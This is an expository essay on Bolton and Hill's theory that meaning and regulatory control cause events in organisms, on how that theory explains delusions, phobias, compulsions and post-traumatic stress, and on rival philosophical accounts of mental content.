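A thermostat also has most of these marks, and an ice cube held against it can make it register the wrong room temperature. Bolton and Hill can accept this, because they themselves compare organisms with machines. They say that an aeroplane's design refers to the purpose of building it, which is flight, and to what each component contributes to that purpose. This gives standards for correct construction and for mistakes, and they apply "design" to organisms in the same sense. Their two kinds of causality therefore separate things that have functions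 from things that have none, and not strictly living things from everything else, although only living things had functions before there were artefacts.

### Broken parts and unusual conditions

A patient with a resting pulse of 45 beats a minute, where about 70 is typical, may have nerve damage from toxins that affects control of the heart, or may simply be very fit. Bolton and Hill use this contrast to show that a doctor can't identify a failure from the pulse rate alone. At rest the body needs about five litres of blood a minute. A heart that pumps 70 millilitres per beat needs 70 beats to supply this, while a trained heart that pumps 110 millilitres needs only 45. If the untrained heart slowed to 45 beats without pumping more per beat, it would supply only about three litres.

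A fast pulse can have different causes too. High on a mountain, the air pressure is low, so each breath brings a climber less oxygen. Receptors in her neck detect the low oxygen in her blood, and her brainstem speeds up her breathing and heartbeat. Every part of the system is working as it evolved to. An explanation of her fast pulse has to mention what the receptors detected and what the response is for.

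Suppose a tumour has pressed on and destroyed the nerve that slows the heart. The heart races although nothing in the patient's situation requires it. The damage follows physical law and has no goal, so Bolton and Hill class it as a non-intentional cause. But physical law alone does not explain why the pulse rose, since the same tumour pressing on a nerve that speeds up the heart would have slowed the pulse. As den Boer explains, physical events can undermine intentional processes only by disturbing the rules and information involved in them. Bolton and Hill therefore start with how the system normally works, whatever disrupts it.

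According to Eavy, Bolton and Hill count a climber's fast pulse at altitude as a functional failure with an intentional cause. "Failure" seems wrong here, because the climber would be worse off if her heart did not speed up. Their example of raised cholesterol is more convincing. It may place greater demands on the regulatory system than the system evolved to meet, or it may alter the system's setting. A mechanism can also become harmful when people live near "the limits of their physiological design". A patient can then be ill even though no part of her was broken to begin with. They offer a similar explanation of some mental disorders.

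### Genes and proteins

Bolton and Hill find the same marks in the way cells make proteins. A cell copies a stretch of DNA into RNA, then adds one amino acid to the growing protein for each successive triplet of RNA bases. Biologists can alter the adaptor molecules that pair triplets with amino acids, so the pairing is a convention in Bolton and Hill's sense. In sickle-cell disease, one changed base leads the cell to insert valine into haemoglobin in place of glutamic acid. The changed DNA obeys the same laws as the original, and it contains an error only in relation to what haemoglobin does. Whether it counts as an error also depends on the conditions, because a single copy of the changed gene helps protect people against malaria.

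Bolton and Gillett later explained that a gene codes for a protein in the sense that, in a normal cell, its DNA sequence produces that protein through a long series of steps. The gene contains no miniature protein and has no plan. But they argue that the end result is in a sense present from the start, as instructions, so one can explain what happens in the cell by the result it leads to. They do not extend this to evolution as a whole, which follows no instructions and depends on copying errors for the variation that natural selection acts on.

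### How evolution and childhood multiply the rules

When an egg rolls out of her nest, a greylag goose stretches out her neck and pulls the egg back with her bill. In the 1930s Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen found that if someone takes the egg away once she has started, she may continue the movement back to the nest without it. The rule she follows is almost as fixed as the ones that control her blood pressure. Bolton and Hill hold that evolution gradually freed behaviour from such fixed rules, most of all in human beings, who acquire many sets of rules during their lives.

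Some of what guides a child comes from her genes, but much of her brain's wiring forms after birth, as she deals with the people and things around her. Bolton and Hill speak of a "succession of designs", because experience can change the rules by which a system works. They follow the developmental psychologists Jean Piaget and Lev Vygotsky in holding that thought grows out of action. A baby learns about cups by grasping and dropping them long before she can think about one that isn't there.

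Suppose a girl learns at home that crying makes her father angry, and at her grandmother's house that crying brings a hug. She now has two rules for the same feeling and can do what suits each house, which a creature with a single rule could not. But she has to recognise which rule applies, and she may get it wrong, for instance by hiding her distress from a teacher who would have helped. When her father and grandmother are in the same room, the two rules conflict. A rule can also conflict with what Bolton and Hill call natural inclinations, such as crying when sad, and the girl may obey her father's rule so well that nobody finds out she is miserable.

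Acquired rules are also less well tested. Natural selection tested the rules for blood pressure over millions of years, whereas the girl may have learned hers from one irritable man. Bolton and Hill's picture of a steady advance up the evolutionary scale is too simple, since honeybees learn which flowers have nectar and people blink at a puff of air. But their explanation of why flexibility is risky does not depend on that picture.

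### Regulation without extra energy

Den Boer noted that the second edition of *Mind, Meaning and Mental Disorder* kept the core idea of the 1996 edition. Bolton and Grant Gillett, a philosopher and neurosurgeon, made a larger revision in 2019, extending the theory to all of medicine. They mainly use the term "regulatory control" where Bolton and Hill had used "intentional causality", and they explain regulatory control by contrasting it with exchanges of energy.

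Bolton and Gillett start from a puzzle that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger discussed in 1944. The universe as a whole tends towards disorder, yet living things keep themselves orderly for years. They do this by taking energy from their surroundings, but they also have to control when and where they release it. Bolton and Gillett take an example from the biochemist Nick Lane. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's usable energy, maintain at least 150 millivolts across a membrane about five nanometres thick. This is a field of about 30 million volts per metre, which Lane compares to a bolt of lightning. If the cell loses control of this charge, electrons escape and form damaging free radicals, and the cell may die. The equations of physics hold in dying and healthy cells alike, so we cannot tell from them alone that anything has gone wrong.

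Bolton and Gillett compare a cell to a factory that makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen by the Haber process. The reaction obeys the same equations inside and outside the factory, but the factory adds gates and valves that keep the temperature, pressure and gas supply within limits. An engineer has to know about these controls to explain why a gate cut off the hydrogen when it did. Unlike the equations, the controls can fail, for example if a hinge rusts or a saboteur uses a fake key. People design factories, but Bolton and Gillett argue that mutation and natural selection have given organisms the same kind of controls.

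They conclude that an event in a cell does not have two competing causes, one physical and one regulatory, because the energy equations and the account of the controls explain different things. This shows that regulation needs no mysterious extra force, but it may not satisfy someone who thinks the physical process that operated the control was already enough to cause the event.

They find further support in cases where no energy flows from cause to effect. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer describes a bomb that an electric current prevents from going off. Pressing a button cuts the current, and the bomb explodes, although the button sent nothing to it. Many biological processes work this way. In the bacterium *E. coli*, a protein blocks the genes for digesting lactose until lactose is present. In the control of blood pressure, a person's heart speeds up when she stands because her baroreceptors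 have fired less.

Bolton and Gillett remark that the philosophers' examples all involve mechanisms with functions, but examples without them are easy to find. In Den Boer's example, an apple falls because its twig gives way, though the twig does not push it. So these cases show that causation is not always a transfer of energy, but they don't distinguish regulation from the rest of nature.

### Going wrong and being wrong

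Bolton and Gillett insist that biological information is semantic: it is about something and can be wrong. Fodor wrote that doubts about intentionality come mostly from a feeling that a physical world has no place for it. Bolton and Gillett agree that a world of nothing but energy exchanges would have no place for it, but they think biology shows that ours is not such a world.

Other philosophers accept information in only a few parts of biology. Paul Griffiths accepts that genes code for proteins but regards most other talk of information in biology as a colourful way of describing correlation and causation. William Bechtel accepts information in the brain and, as an exception, in genes. Bolton and Gillett reply that a single case of information that can be in error refutes the claim that nature contains none. They add that such information is found all over the body, for example in the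 hormones that regulate growth and metabolism, and that hormonal disorders show how it can go wrong.

This reply moves too quickly from malfunction to error. Bolton and Gillett's examples of error include a cell that runs short of oxygen, a cell that mistakes a virus for a useful molecule, and an immune system that attacks the body's own tissue. The cell without oxygen has failed, but it has not mistaken one thing for another. The other two cases are mistakes by Bolton and Hill's definition, because the response suits a different source. Responses to hormones can probably be mistaken in this sense too. The contraceptive pill works partly because the brain responds to its hormones much as it does to those from the ovaries, and so stops sending the signals that lead to ovulation. The case for information outside genes and brains is therefore good, but it has to rest on mistakes of this kind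 rather than on bodily breakdown in general.

### Embodied agency

Bolton and Gillett treat psychology as the study of how a whole organism regulates its dealings with its environment, and physiology as the study of regulation inside the body. They describe the mind as embodied agency, meaning that the person who knows things is a living body and makes things happen. When she pushes open a door, Newton's laws describe the push, but her nervous system controls it and makes her push harder if the door sticks.

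This part of the theory draws on "4E" cognition, a recent approach in cognitive science. It holds that thinking involves the whole body (embodied), depends on constant exchange with the environment (embedded), consists largely in acting on things (enactive), and can use devices outside the head (extended). Bolton and Gillett explain "enactive" as acting on the environment "directly, not via a representation or model". That is hard to reconcile with the encoding thesis of 1996, which held that information stored in the brain guides what a person does. Bolton and Gillett still find codes in genes and throughout the body, but a code in their sense only has to make something happen in its receiver and need not depict anything.

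The 2019 version also gives other people a larger role. Information flows from a stone to a person but never back, whereas two people inform and regulate each other, often by talking. Bolton and Gillett argue that a person's ability to act depends partly on whether others recognise her as able to act. They therefore include social and political conditions among the causes of health, and cite the epidemiologist Michael Marmot's argument that low status harms health partly by limiting what people can do.

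They also discuss the experience of being the one who acts. They cite a model by Synofzik and colleagues in which this experience depends both on predicting the results of one's movements and on interpreting those results afterwards. A person can therefore be mistaken about whether she did something herself, and researchers have applied this idea to some symptoms of schizophrenia.

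## How the view explains mental disorders

Bolton and Hill approach a psychiatric symptom as they would an unusual pulse, by first asking how the system behind it normally works. The answer may point to a damaged brain, a rule the patient learned as a child, or a defence that now harms her. Eavy summarises several of these explanations.

### How meaning-guided action breaks down

Some disorders begin with a physical cause that gives the patient no reason for what she comes to think. Heavy amphetamine use, for example, can make a woman suspicious of her neighbors without giving her any evidence against them. Her response to the suspicion does involve information and goals, because she watches the neighbors, notices whatever looks odd and acts on it. So even when a disorder has a chemical origin, much of what a doctor sees comes from processes that still respond to information.

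In other cases nothing has broken. A girl with a violent father may learn to wake at the sound of a footstep, which makes sense in that house. Twenty years later she lives alone, and she still wakes whenever someone walks across the floor above. Her brain probably differs from that of a sound sleeper, but this doesn't show that anything damaged it. A reader's comment on Psychiatry at the Margins' *Mental Disorders in Entangled Brains* makes a similar point with an imaginary country where people keep all their money as paper notes in boxes under their beds. The boxes may empty because insects eat the notes or because the harvest fails. There is a shortage of notes either way, but only the insects damage the notes themselves.

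Acquired rules can also conflict, as they did for the girl whose father punished crying and whose grandmother rewarded it. The conflict is worse when both rules concern the same person. A child abused by her caregiver has reason both to keep away from him and to stay close, so whatever she does breaks one of her rules. The last chapter of the Oxford University Press edition discusses childhood sexual abuse together with borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by intense and unstable relationships. Such a conflict could explain why an adult clings to someone one day and runs from him the next. It can't be the whole explanation, since many people with the diagnosis were never abused.

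A person's account of her beliefs may also differ from the beliefs themselves. Someone who takes an umbrella because she believes it is raining needs a second belief, about the first, to explain why she took it. Bolton and Hill think that people understand their own minds with a sort of theory, which they learn partly from their families and which may be wrong. A boy whose parents called him tired whenever he was angry may become a man who slams doors because he is angry but, relying on the theory he learned, sincerely says he is tired. Eavy says that Bolton and Hill allow that a person may even end up with two conflicting systems of beliefs and desires, each producing its own behaviour.

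Bolton and Hill also describe core beliefs, which almost any action presupposes: that I exist, that there is a world, and that what I do affects it. Nobody can test these in the way they test ordinary beliefs. A person who doubted that her actions had effects could not settle the question by experiment, because to set one up she would have to assume that they did. Bolton and Hill hold that losing a core belief makes action impossible or pointless and damages the capacity for rational judgement.

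This is plausible for someone so depressed that she stays in bed because nothing she does seems to matter. It fits less well with Cotard's delusion, in which patients say they are dead. Some stop eating, but others keep their appointments and argue with their doctors, which they could hardly do if they had lost the belief that they exist. Their condition looks more like a mismatch between what they believe and what they say they believe.

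Finally, some symptoms may be attempts to cope. Bolton told Aftab that psychological approaches undermine the view that mental disorder is only a deficit, because what the clinician sees may include the patient's efforts to deal with a major challenge. He compared this with the body, which uses much of its resources to defend itself against toxins and repair damage. Those defences can also go wrong. A fever helps fight an infection, but a very high one can kill. If a symptom is a defence, removing it without dealing with the original problem may leave the patient worse off.

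### Schizophrenia

The woman who thinks her neighbours are poisoning her has a kind of delusion common in schizophrenia. Her belief represents her soup, her tap water and the air outside as dangerous, and it regulates what she eats and whether she opens a window. It guides her actions as beliefs normally do. On Bolton and Hill's account, the problem occurs earlier, in how she tests what she believes.

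Most people test their beliefs all day without noticing. If the soup tastes bitter, they try another spoonful or ask someone else to taste it. Bolton and Hill suggest that people with schizophrenia find this kind of testing difficult. The bitter taste then stays unexplained, and so does the laughter on the stairs. But the woman still has to eat, and she can't decide what to eat until she has a settled view of her food. Eavy reports Bolton and Hill's suggestion that delusions compensate for the difficulty in testing by providing certainty, which helps patients to go on acting. The woman's delusion gives her a settled view of her food, so she can open a tin with confidence, but no evidence will change her belief.

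A purely biological account would leave out what the delusion does for her. Giotakos (2023), in *Modelling disruptions of intentionality in psychosis*, describes delusions as the patient's attempt to understand "aberrantly salient" experiences, in which trivial events strike her as important. Many researchers share this hypothesis. On this view, as on Bolton and Hill's, the delusion is a response to an earlier disturbance. But Bolton and Hill also think the delusion helps her to act, and a patient could make sense of her experiences without ever acting on the result.

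That difference matters because some delusions seem to lead to no action at all. Matthews argues in *Existenz* that bizarre delusions can consist of moods similar to those of mystical experience, which come with a powerful sense of having learned something. These moods do not motivate "this-worldly action", but they help to explain why the patient is so certain. If Matthews is right, certainty can arise without helping the patient act. Bolton and Hill could reply that a patient who is sure she is an empress finds it easier to put up with sweeping the ward. The reply is not absurd, but it would mean that almost any delusion could count as helping the patient act.

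The hypothesis makes one prediction that could turn out to be false. If a patient loses her delusion but still has difficulty testing beliefs, she should find it harder to decide what to do. Many people become depressed and inactive after an episode of psychosis, but this is weak support for the prediction because losing a job or feeling ashamed of what happened could also explain it.

The blog post *psychodynamic psychiatry* (2025) proposes instead that people become and remain psychotic partly because they are unconsciously avoiding suffering. On this view, it might hurt the woman less to believe that her neighbours plot against her than to admit that nobody thinks about her at all. The post rejects the idea that such motives are a "psychological overlay" on a more biological illness, and Bolton and Hill would agree. But they think the delusion protects her from paralysing uncertainty rather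 than pain. A clinician might tell which explanation fits a particular patient by noticing whether the delusion grows stronger when she faces a decision or when she feels lonely.

Computational psychiatry, which fits mathematical models of learning to people's choices, supports the claim about testing better than the claim about compensation. In *Paranoia as a deficit in non-social belief updating* (2020), Reed and colleagues asked people to choose repeatedly among three options whose chances of giving a reward changed without warning. The task involved no other people. The more paranoid participants expected more change than there was, and they often abandoned an option that had just given a reward. Rats given repeated doses of methamphetamine behaved similarly.

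In 2024 Suthaharan and colleagues gave a similar task to monkeys. Three monkeys with damage to part of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, switched erratically, much as paranoid people do, while three with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex did not. The groups are small, but the result is what Bolton and Hill would expect if a non-intentional cause can alter a setting, in this case how changeable the animal takes the world to be. Neither study examined whether a fixed belief brings relief from this instability. Changing one's mind too readily about cards also doesn't obviously fit with the woman's refusal to change her belief about the soup. Bolton and Hill's hypothesis would explain the mismatch, because she would cling to one belief when little else seemed settled, but this still needs to be tested.

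Bolton and Hill also think that some people have a low threshold for stress, and that this may be "a design fault with non-intentional origins". A letter from the landlord threatening eviction might annoy one tenant and send another into a psychotic episode. Genes or early brain development could have given the second tenant a low threshold. But the letter is stressful only because of what it says, so the episode also has an intentional cause. A doctor would need to consider both the threat of eviction and the tenant's threshold to understand why only this tenant had an episode.

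Giotakos develops a similar idea with the "cusp catastrophe" model, which mathematicians devised to describe sudden jumps in systems that change gradually. In its usual form, symptoms *x* settle at a level where *x*³ − *bx* = *a*. The variable *a* stands for current stress and *b* for background risk, such as genes or early adversity, each measured from an arbitrary zero. When *b* is zero or less, each level of stress has one level of symptoms, and the two rise together. When *b* is 3, symptoms climb slowly to −1 as stress rises to 2, and then jump to 2. They don't jump back down until stress falls to −2.

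The model would explain why a minor upset can trigger a relapse, and why removing the upset often fails to end the relapse. Giotakos cites earlier uses of the model for suicide and drug use but does not fit it to data from patients with psychosis. For now, it therefore shows only that a low threshold could produce this pattern.

### Anxiety disorders

Bolton and Hill start their explanation of anxiety disorders with normal anxiety, which they think evolved to detect danger. An anxious state represents something as dangerous and prepares the person to escape it, avoid it or keep watch. It is the human counterpart of the deer's alarm, so false alarms do not by themselves show that anything is wrong.

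The calculation for the deer also shows what would be wrong in a mental disorder. Imagine a man who crosses the road whenever he sees a dog, because one bit him when he was six. Suppose a bite would be five hundred times as bad for him as having to cross. He should then cross if the chance of a bite is above one in five hundred. In a town full of strays that might be true, and his caution would be healthy. If the dogs he meets are all on leads and the chance is one in a hundred thousand, the trouble of crossing far outweighs the risk it avoids.

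A scan of his brain might look the same in both towns. It would show that his alarm was active, but not whether the dogs were dangerous, so it would not show whether the alarm was performing its function. That is the main thing a purely biological account of his phobia would leave out.

The view must also explain why he doesn't learn. As a boy he could reasonably have learned to fear dogs that growl, but he learned to fear all of them. Bolton and Hill count both over-extending representations and failing to test them among the ways disorder arises. His avoidance makes it harder for him to test his fear. He crosses the road whenever he sees a dog and isn't bitten, but he never finds out that he would have been safe anyway. His behaviour is appropriate to what he believes, but it also keeps him from correcting the belief. Cognitive behaviour therapists therefore ask such patients to approach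 what they fear. Related experiments change what a bodily sensation means to a patient, and their results bear on whether meaning itself is a cause.

In *Anxious individuals have difficulty learning the causal statistics of aversive environments* (2015), Browning and colleagues studied a related kind of learning. Volunteers had to work out which of two shapes was more likely to bring an electric shock. The odds stayed the same in one period and kept shifting in another. Recent shocks should get more weight when the odds are shifting. Volunteers with little anxiety made this adjustment, but anxious volunteers made much less of it. Like the man with the dogs, they had trouble judging how much the latest bad experience should change their expectations.

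But Gagne and colleagues found in 2020 that the difficulty is associated with what anxiety and depression have in common, not with anxiety in particular. It also appeared when people were learning about winning money instead of about shocks, which should not happen if the fault lies only in a system for detecting danger. Bolton and Hill could still be right about what anxiety is for, but the fault in some anxious people may lie in a more general kind of learning that the danger system relies on.

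### Obsessive-compulsive disorder

A man with obsessive-compulsive disorder washes his hands forty times a day. Washing is appropriate to dirty hands, so by Bolton and Hill's test some state in him represents his hands as dirty. Yet he says he knows they are clean, and the washing embarrasses him. Most people stop washing when they see that their hands are clean, but the state that drives his washing persists despite evidence he accepts.

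Bolton and Hill hold that thought is for planning action, and that a conflict between what a person represents and what he does can stop the planning from working. A man who washes compulsively may get a few minutes' relief from it, and so learn to wash again the next time he feels afraid. Other compulsions have no practical connection with what the person fears. A girl might tap the door frame four times so that her mother will not die. The tapping can't protect her mother, but it gives the girl something to do about a danger she can't control. In Bolton and Hill's terms, it may preserve her core belief that what she does makes a difference.

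Neuroscientists often attribute compulsions to overactive loops between the frontal cortex and deeper structures that help select actions. This could explain why the girl repeats herself, but not why she taps for her mother rather than the cat, or why she panics if someone interrupts her at three.

Bolton told Aftab that irreducible psychological causes fit well with what he knew from cognitive behavioural models of obsessive-compulsive disorder and other anxiety disorders, but he was not inclined to generalise to every case even of these. He had good reason to be cautious. Some children develop compulsions almost overnight, and some researchers suspect an immune reaction to an infection, although others dispute this. If an immune reaction is responsible in even a few of these children, the same compulsion could have quite different causes in different patients.

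*Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence* (Vaghi et al., 2017) reports results unusually close to what Bolton and Hill describe. Before each particle appeared, participants moved a bucket around a circle to catch it and said how confident they were. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder were about as confident as other people, and their confidence rose and fell for the same good reasons. But they moved the bucket too far after each miss. They seemed to know where the particles were going but to be unable to use that knowledge.

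In 2020 Seow and Gillan gave a similar task to 437 people online. They also found a weaker link between confidence and action in people with more obsessive-compulsive symptoms, but they found it in people with several other kinds of symptoms too. In their data the problem was more with confidence, which was too high and responded too little to the evidence. So there is decent support for a gap between what compulsive people say they believe and what they do, but it is still unclear whether the problem lies in the stated beliefs or the actions.

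### Post-traumatic stress

Suppose a lorry ran a red light and hit a woman's car. Months later, the screech of a bus's brakes makes her throw up her arms, and pictures of the lorry come into her mind while she is cooking. Her mental state represents a collision as about to happen, and it regulates how she moves, where she looks and which streets she will walk down. All this would have been appropriate in the seconds before the crash. Her brain has stored information about the crash, but it seems not to have stored the fact that the crash is over.

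Bolton and Hill discuss post-traumatic stress disorder alongside other conditions in which distressing thoughts keep coming back. Their view that thought is for planning action suggests why these thoughts return. Normally someone who remembers a danger works out what to do about it and moves on. The woman had no time to react to the lorry, and no plan would have helped. To get to work, she also needs to believe that crossing a junction is safe enough, but the memory contradicts that belief. She can't act on both the belief and the memory, so she avoids junctions and pushes the memory away, and the contradiction remains.

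Doctors could measure her stress hormones and startle reflex and find both abnormal, but this would not explain why a bus upsets her and a motorcycle doesn't, or why she feels worse since learning that the driver was texting. Still, Bolton and Hill do not look for a trauma behind every symptom. They describe certain therapies as "backward trauma hunting", a phrase Fulford cited in his review for Times Higher Education.

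In *Neural patterns differentiate traumatic from sad autobiographical memories in PTSD* (2023), Perl and colleagues scanned the brains of 28 people with the disorder while they listened to accounts of their own memories. When two people's sad memories had similar content, activity in their hippocampus, a structure essential for memory, was also similar. This was not true of traumatic memories. The finding suggests that the brain handles traumatic memories differently from other memories, even very unhappy ones. That fits the idea that the woman's state functions less like a record of the crash than like a warning of one. But the study compared patterns of brain activity, not what those patterns led people to do, and by Bolton and Hill's definition, what a state leads someone to do determines its content.

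### "Radical failure of intentionality"

Bolton later considered, in a 2001 article and again in his book *What Is Mental Disorder?* (2008), whether mental disorders might be "radical failures" of intentionality. Giotakos explains that, on this proposal, a mind is in good order to the extent that its states have appropriate objects and appropriate connections with one another. It fails if a state has the wrong object, as when a man is terrified of buttons; if the connection between states is wrong, as when someone giggles at news she finds dreadful; or if a state has no object, as when a person wakes in dread of nothing in particular.

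The word "radical" has to exclude ordinary mistakes. A deer that runs from a shadow also has the wrong object, but nobody would call it ill. Presumably a failure is radical when the person can't correct it by the usual means, or when nothing in her situation makes it intelligible, but these are different tests. The woman with the neighbours can't correct her failure by the usual means, yet it might be intelligible if the neighbours really had been cruel to her.

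Giotakos applies the idea to psychosis and proposes that when background risk is high, patients' mental states lose their objects altogether. This seems wrong for most delusions. The woman's fear has a definite object, poison, even though there is no poison. Giotakos also cites experiments in which psychotic patients were too ready to see actions as intentional, for instance by taking an accidental bump for a deliberate shove. But those experiments concern intention in the everyday sense. They show that patients ascribe too many purposes to other people, not that the patients' own states have stopped being about things.

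Bolton's phrase "radical failure of intentionality" has also been used in medical computing. *Foundations for a realist ontology of mental disease* (Ceusters and Smith, 2010) sets out definitions that would let computers combine psychiatric records from different hospitals. It defines a mental disorder as an abnormal physical part of the patient, located in the structures that support mental processes. A mental disease is the resulting disposition to undergo pathological mental processes, and the disease course is what happens to the patient over time. A patient could therefore have the disease during a month without symptoms. Ceusters and Smith describe a mentally healthy person as one whose perceptions and emotions fit reality and who behaves appropriately, and they say that this "corresponds in part" with Bolton's phrase.

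The agreement is more limited than it sounds, because Ceusters and Smith require a physical abnormality behind every mental disease, whereas Bolton and Hill think a disorder can arise from physically normal parts when a person's rules conflict or her circumstances change. The woman who wakes at every footstep might therefore have no mental disease in Ceusters and Smith's scheme, however badly she sleeps.

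Bolton also did not settle on the definition they credit to him, that mental disorder is a breakdown of meaningful connections. *What Is Mental Disorder?*, a review in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, reports that his book examines and rejects this idea. He even disliked the word "disorder", because mental life remains orderly and meaningful in many of these conditions. This fits his earlier explanation of delusions and phobias, which depends on finding the sense in them. Defining mental disorder is a separate problem, because a theory can explain why someone is terrified of dogs without establishing whether he is ill.

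### Is there a person in the theory?

Fulford admired the clinical chapter of Bolton and Hill's book but objected that "there are no people in their book", only minds, mechanisms and systems that process information. He contrasted it with a son's memoir of his mother, a dinner lady who killed herself. In her last note she told her husband that she felt alone and could see only decay around her. Fulford said that crude biological psychiatry would have offered her a pill, and that Bolton and Hill would in principle offer her reprogramming. Either might have saved her life, but he doubted that either could have given her a meaningful future.

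Other reviewers questioned the book's usefulness to clinicians. Den Boer thought it was probably too theoretical for those in practice, and the reviewer in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* warned that clinicians who wanted evidence of best practice would find "abstractions only".

Bolton and Hill have a fair answer to the charge of reprogramming. On their theory, a clinician has to find out what a patient believes by asking questions such as what the patient is afraid of, and nobody can reprogram a computer that way. In the dinner lady's case, the clinician would have had to ask what months of coping had required of her and whether anybody had noticed how lonely she was. Those questions are about a person's life, even if Bolton and Hill then describe the answers in terms of information.

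The answer meets only part of Fulford's objection. The theory treats a person's goals as part of what gives her beliefs their content, and it can explain why she fails to reach those goals, but it offers little account of which goals would make her life worth living. Bolton's later work is closer to Fulford on this point. He told Aftab that the problems people bring to a clinic are typically ones they find unmanageable or intolerable, and in *What Is Mental Disorder?* he described healthcare as a response to the individual who has them.

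Garson (2024) raises a different worry about the individual in *Madness as strategy*, arguing that when doctors explain distress as a breakdown inside the patient, they draw attention away from its social and political causes. Patients can also be harmed, on this account, by seeing their own experiences and choices as products of an inner fault. The criticism applies less to Bolton and Hill than to most, since they trace many symptoms to families and circumstances and regard some of them as ways of coping. But they still describe the result as a disruption of something in the patient. Bolton defended that focus to Aftab on practical grounds, saying that individuals are the ones who become ill and that healthcare looks to their bodies and minds for "processes that offer opportunities for change". A therapist can help the man with his fear of dogs in this way, but can do much less for the tenant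 whose landlord is about to evict him.

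## Rival accounts of how a state gets its content

Bolton and Hill's test implies that the compulsive hand-washer has a state that represents his hands as dirty, whatever he says about them. They assume that what a state makes someone do is the best guide to what it is about, and many philosophers disagree. Some look instead at what causes the state. Others agree that behaviour matters but give it a different role, and a few deny that a state like this has any content.

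### Looking to causes

Fred Dretske's theory starts with natural signs, such as tree rings. On his definition, a state indicates a condition only if the condition holds and, given suitable background conditions, the state makes it certain. A state therefore can't indicate something false. If a tree adds no ring in a terrible summer, its rings stop indicating its age. To allow for error, Dretske adds that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mercury thermometer. The height of the column depends on both temperature and air pressure, so someone could use the same column as a pressure gauge. In a thermometer, the column has the function of indicating temperature, so it can misrepresent the temperature.

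The theory is attractive because scientists can measure how closely a neuron's firing correlates with something in the world. But Dretske himself noticed that certain ocean bacteria pose a problem for it. They contain tiny magnets that pull them down towards low-oxygen mud, where they thrive. An experimenter with a bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. If the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, they have misrepresented where it is. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have represented it correctly. Both descriptions of their function fit the bacteria's history.

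In 1986 Dretske proposed that only a creature that can learn has states with definite contents. Suppose a squirrel can always learn new ways of detecting peanuts, such as the rustle of a particular bag. Then its state could not be about any fixed list of sounds and smells, and the peanut is the only constant. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this proposal seems to rule out errors by an animal's innate senses.

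Fodor objected to any explanation of content by learning. Suppose a child learns to think "dog" when she sees dogs, and the day after her lessons end she mistakes a fox for a dog. A fox would also have made her think "dog" the day before, so perhaps what she learned was "dog or fox". Answering that her teacher meant dogs explains one meaning by another.

Fodor's own theory does without functions, teachers and history. Slightly reworded, his conditions are that an inner symbol "X" means X if:

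1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
2. For all Ys that are not Xs, if Ys as such actually cause "X"s, then their doing so depends asymmetrically on Xs causing "X"s.
3. The dependence in the second condition is synchronic, which means that it holds at one time and is not a matter of which law came first.

Suppose that dogs and foxes both cause someone's "dog" symbol. Foxes cause it only when she takes them for dogs, so if dogs stopped causing it, foxes would too, but dogs would still cause it if foxes stopped. The symbol therefore means dog, and she is wrong about the fox. The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's, in which a bell makes an animal salivate only because food did so earlier. The theory also handles well the fact that being asked "What is a Sheltie?" makes people think of dogs. A theory that appeals to normal conditions has trouble with this case, since being asked a question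 is not abnormal.

Almost any brain state can also have causes that bypass the normal ones. A surgeon's electrode could set off the "dog" neurons whether or not dogs did, which violates the second condition. It is also unclear why a fox's power to make certain neurons fire should depend on a dog's. Fodor can't give the obvious explanation, that the firing means "dog" and the person has mistaken the fox for one, because he is trying to explain what the firing means. Bolton and Hill had suspected that a theory without goals or standards would have this kind of problem.

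Karen Neander keeps Dretske's emphasis on causes but appeals to a different function. On her theory, a perceptual state represents what the system evolved to respond to by producing that state. If natural selection favoured a visual system partly because it went into a certain state when something red was in view, that state represents red. The system also evolved to respond to the light coming off red things, so Neander adds that the state is about the object if the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

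Neander's best argument is that selection can favour only a sensitivity that some ancestor had. Eyes have never been sensitive to whether something is nourishing, so they did not evolve to detect nourishment. Her theory also fits mainstream research on vision, which holds that the brain first registers an object's surface features and then uses them to identify the object. However, the theory covers only perception. A thought about tomorrow can't be caused by tomorrow, so she needs something further to explain such thoughts.

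### Looking to use and success

On Millikan's theory, a sign means whatever had to be true for it to help its users in the past, as with the monkeys' alarm calls. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger at that time and place, so the slap means that there is danger here and now. It can mean this even though most slaps may be false alarms, as long as enough past slaps were accurate. This is an advantage over Dretske's theory, which requires certainty. There is also little reason to say that the slap is about light or sound, since diving helped beavers escape predators.

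Paul Pietroski invented a creature called the kimu to challenge Millikan's theory. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the sunrise, and this keeps them away from the snorfs, which hunt in the valley at dawn. The trait spreads only because it helps kimu avoid snorfs. On Millikan's theory the state therefore means something like "fewer snorfs this way", although a kimu might not recognise a snorf in front of it. Pietroski remarks that the kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorfs if you planted a red flag among them.

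Millikan accepts the result, replying that a tortoise can presumably think about food even though it can't see that the food is nourishing. The case is awkward for Bolton and Hill too, because they make appropriate behaviour depend on the animal's goals. If a kimu's goal is to enjoy the colour, walking towards the flag is appropriate when the flag is red, but if its goal is whatever the climbing evolved to achieve, doing so is a disastrous mistake. Bolton and Hill mostly appeal to evolution, as Millikan does, but the kimu's own preferences look like goals as well.

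Brains have many parts that affect one another, and it is often hard to say which part is the user of which signal. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) therefore drops the requirement that there be a user. His theory, varitel semantics, starts from the tasks at which a whole system succeeds. An outcome counts as a task if the system achieves it from various starting points and in various conditions, and if selection, learning or a contribution to survival has helped to keep the system producing it. He also admits tasks that a designer intended. Shea then looks inside the system for parts whose states correlate with conditions in the world, and asks which of those correlations explain the system's success.

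Suppose an animal learns that it gets more food by choosing whichever of two collections has more items. A state in its brain correlates with the number of items, the area they cover and the pattern of light on its retina. The correlation with light helps explain why the animal chooses well, but only because the light correlates with the number. The correlation with number explains this directly, so Shea calls its role "unmediated", and the state represents number. As a practical test, he suggests asking which correlation would most improve the animal's performance if it became stronger, and most damage it if it became weaker.

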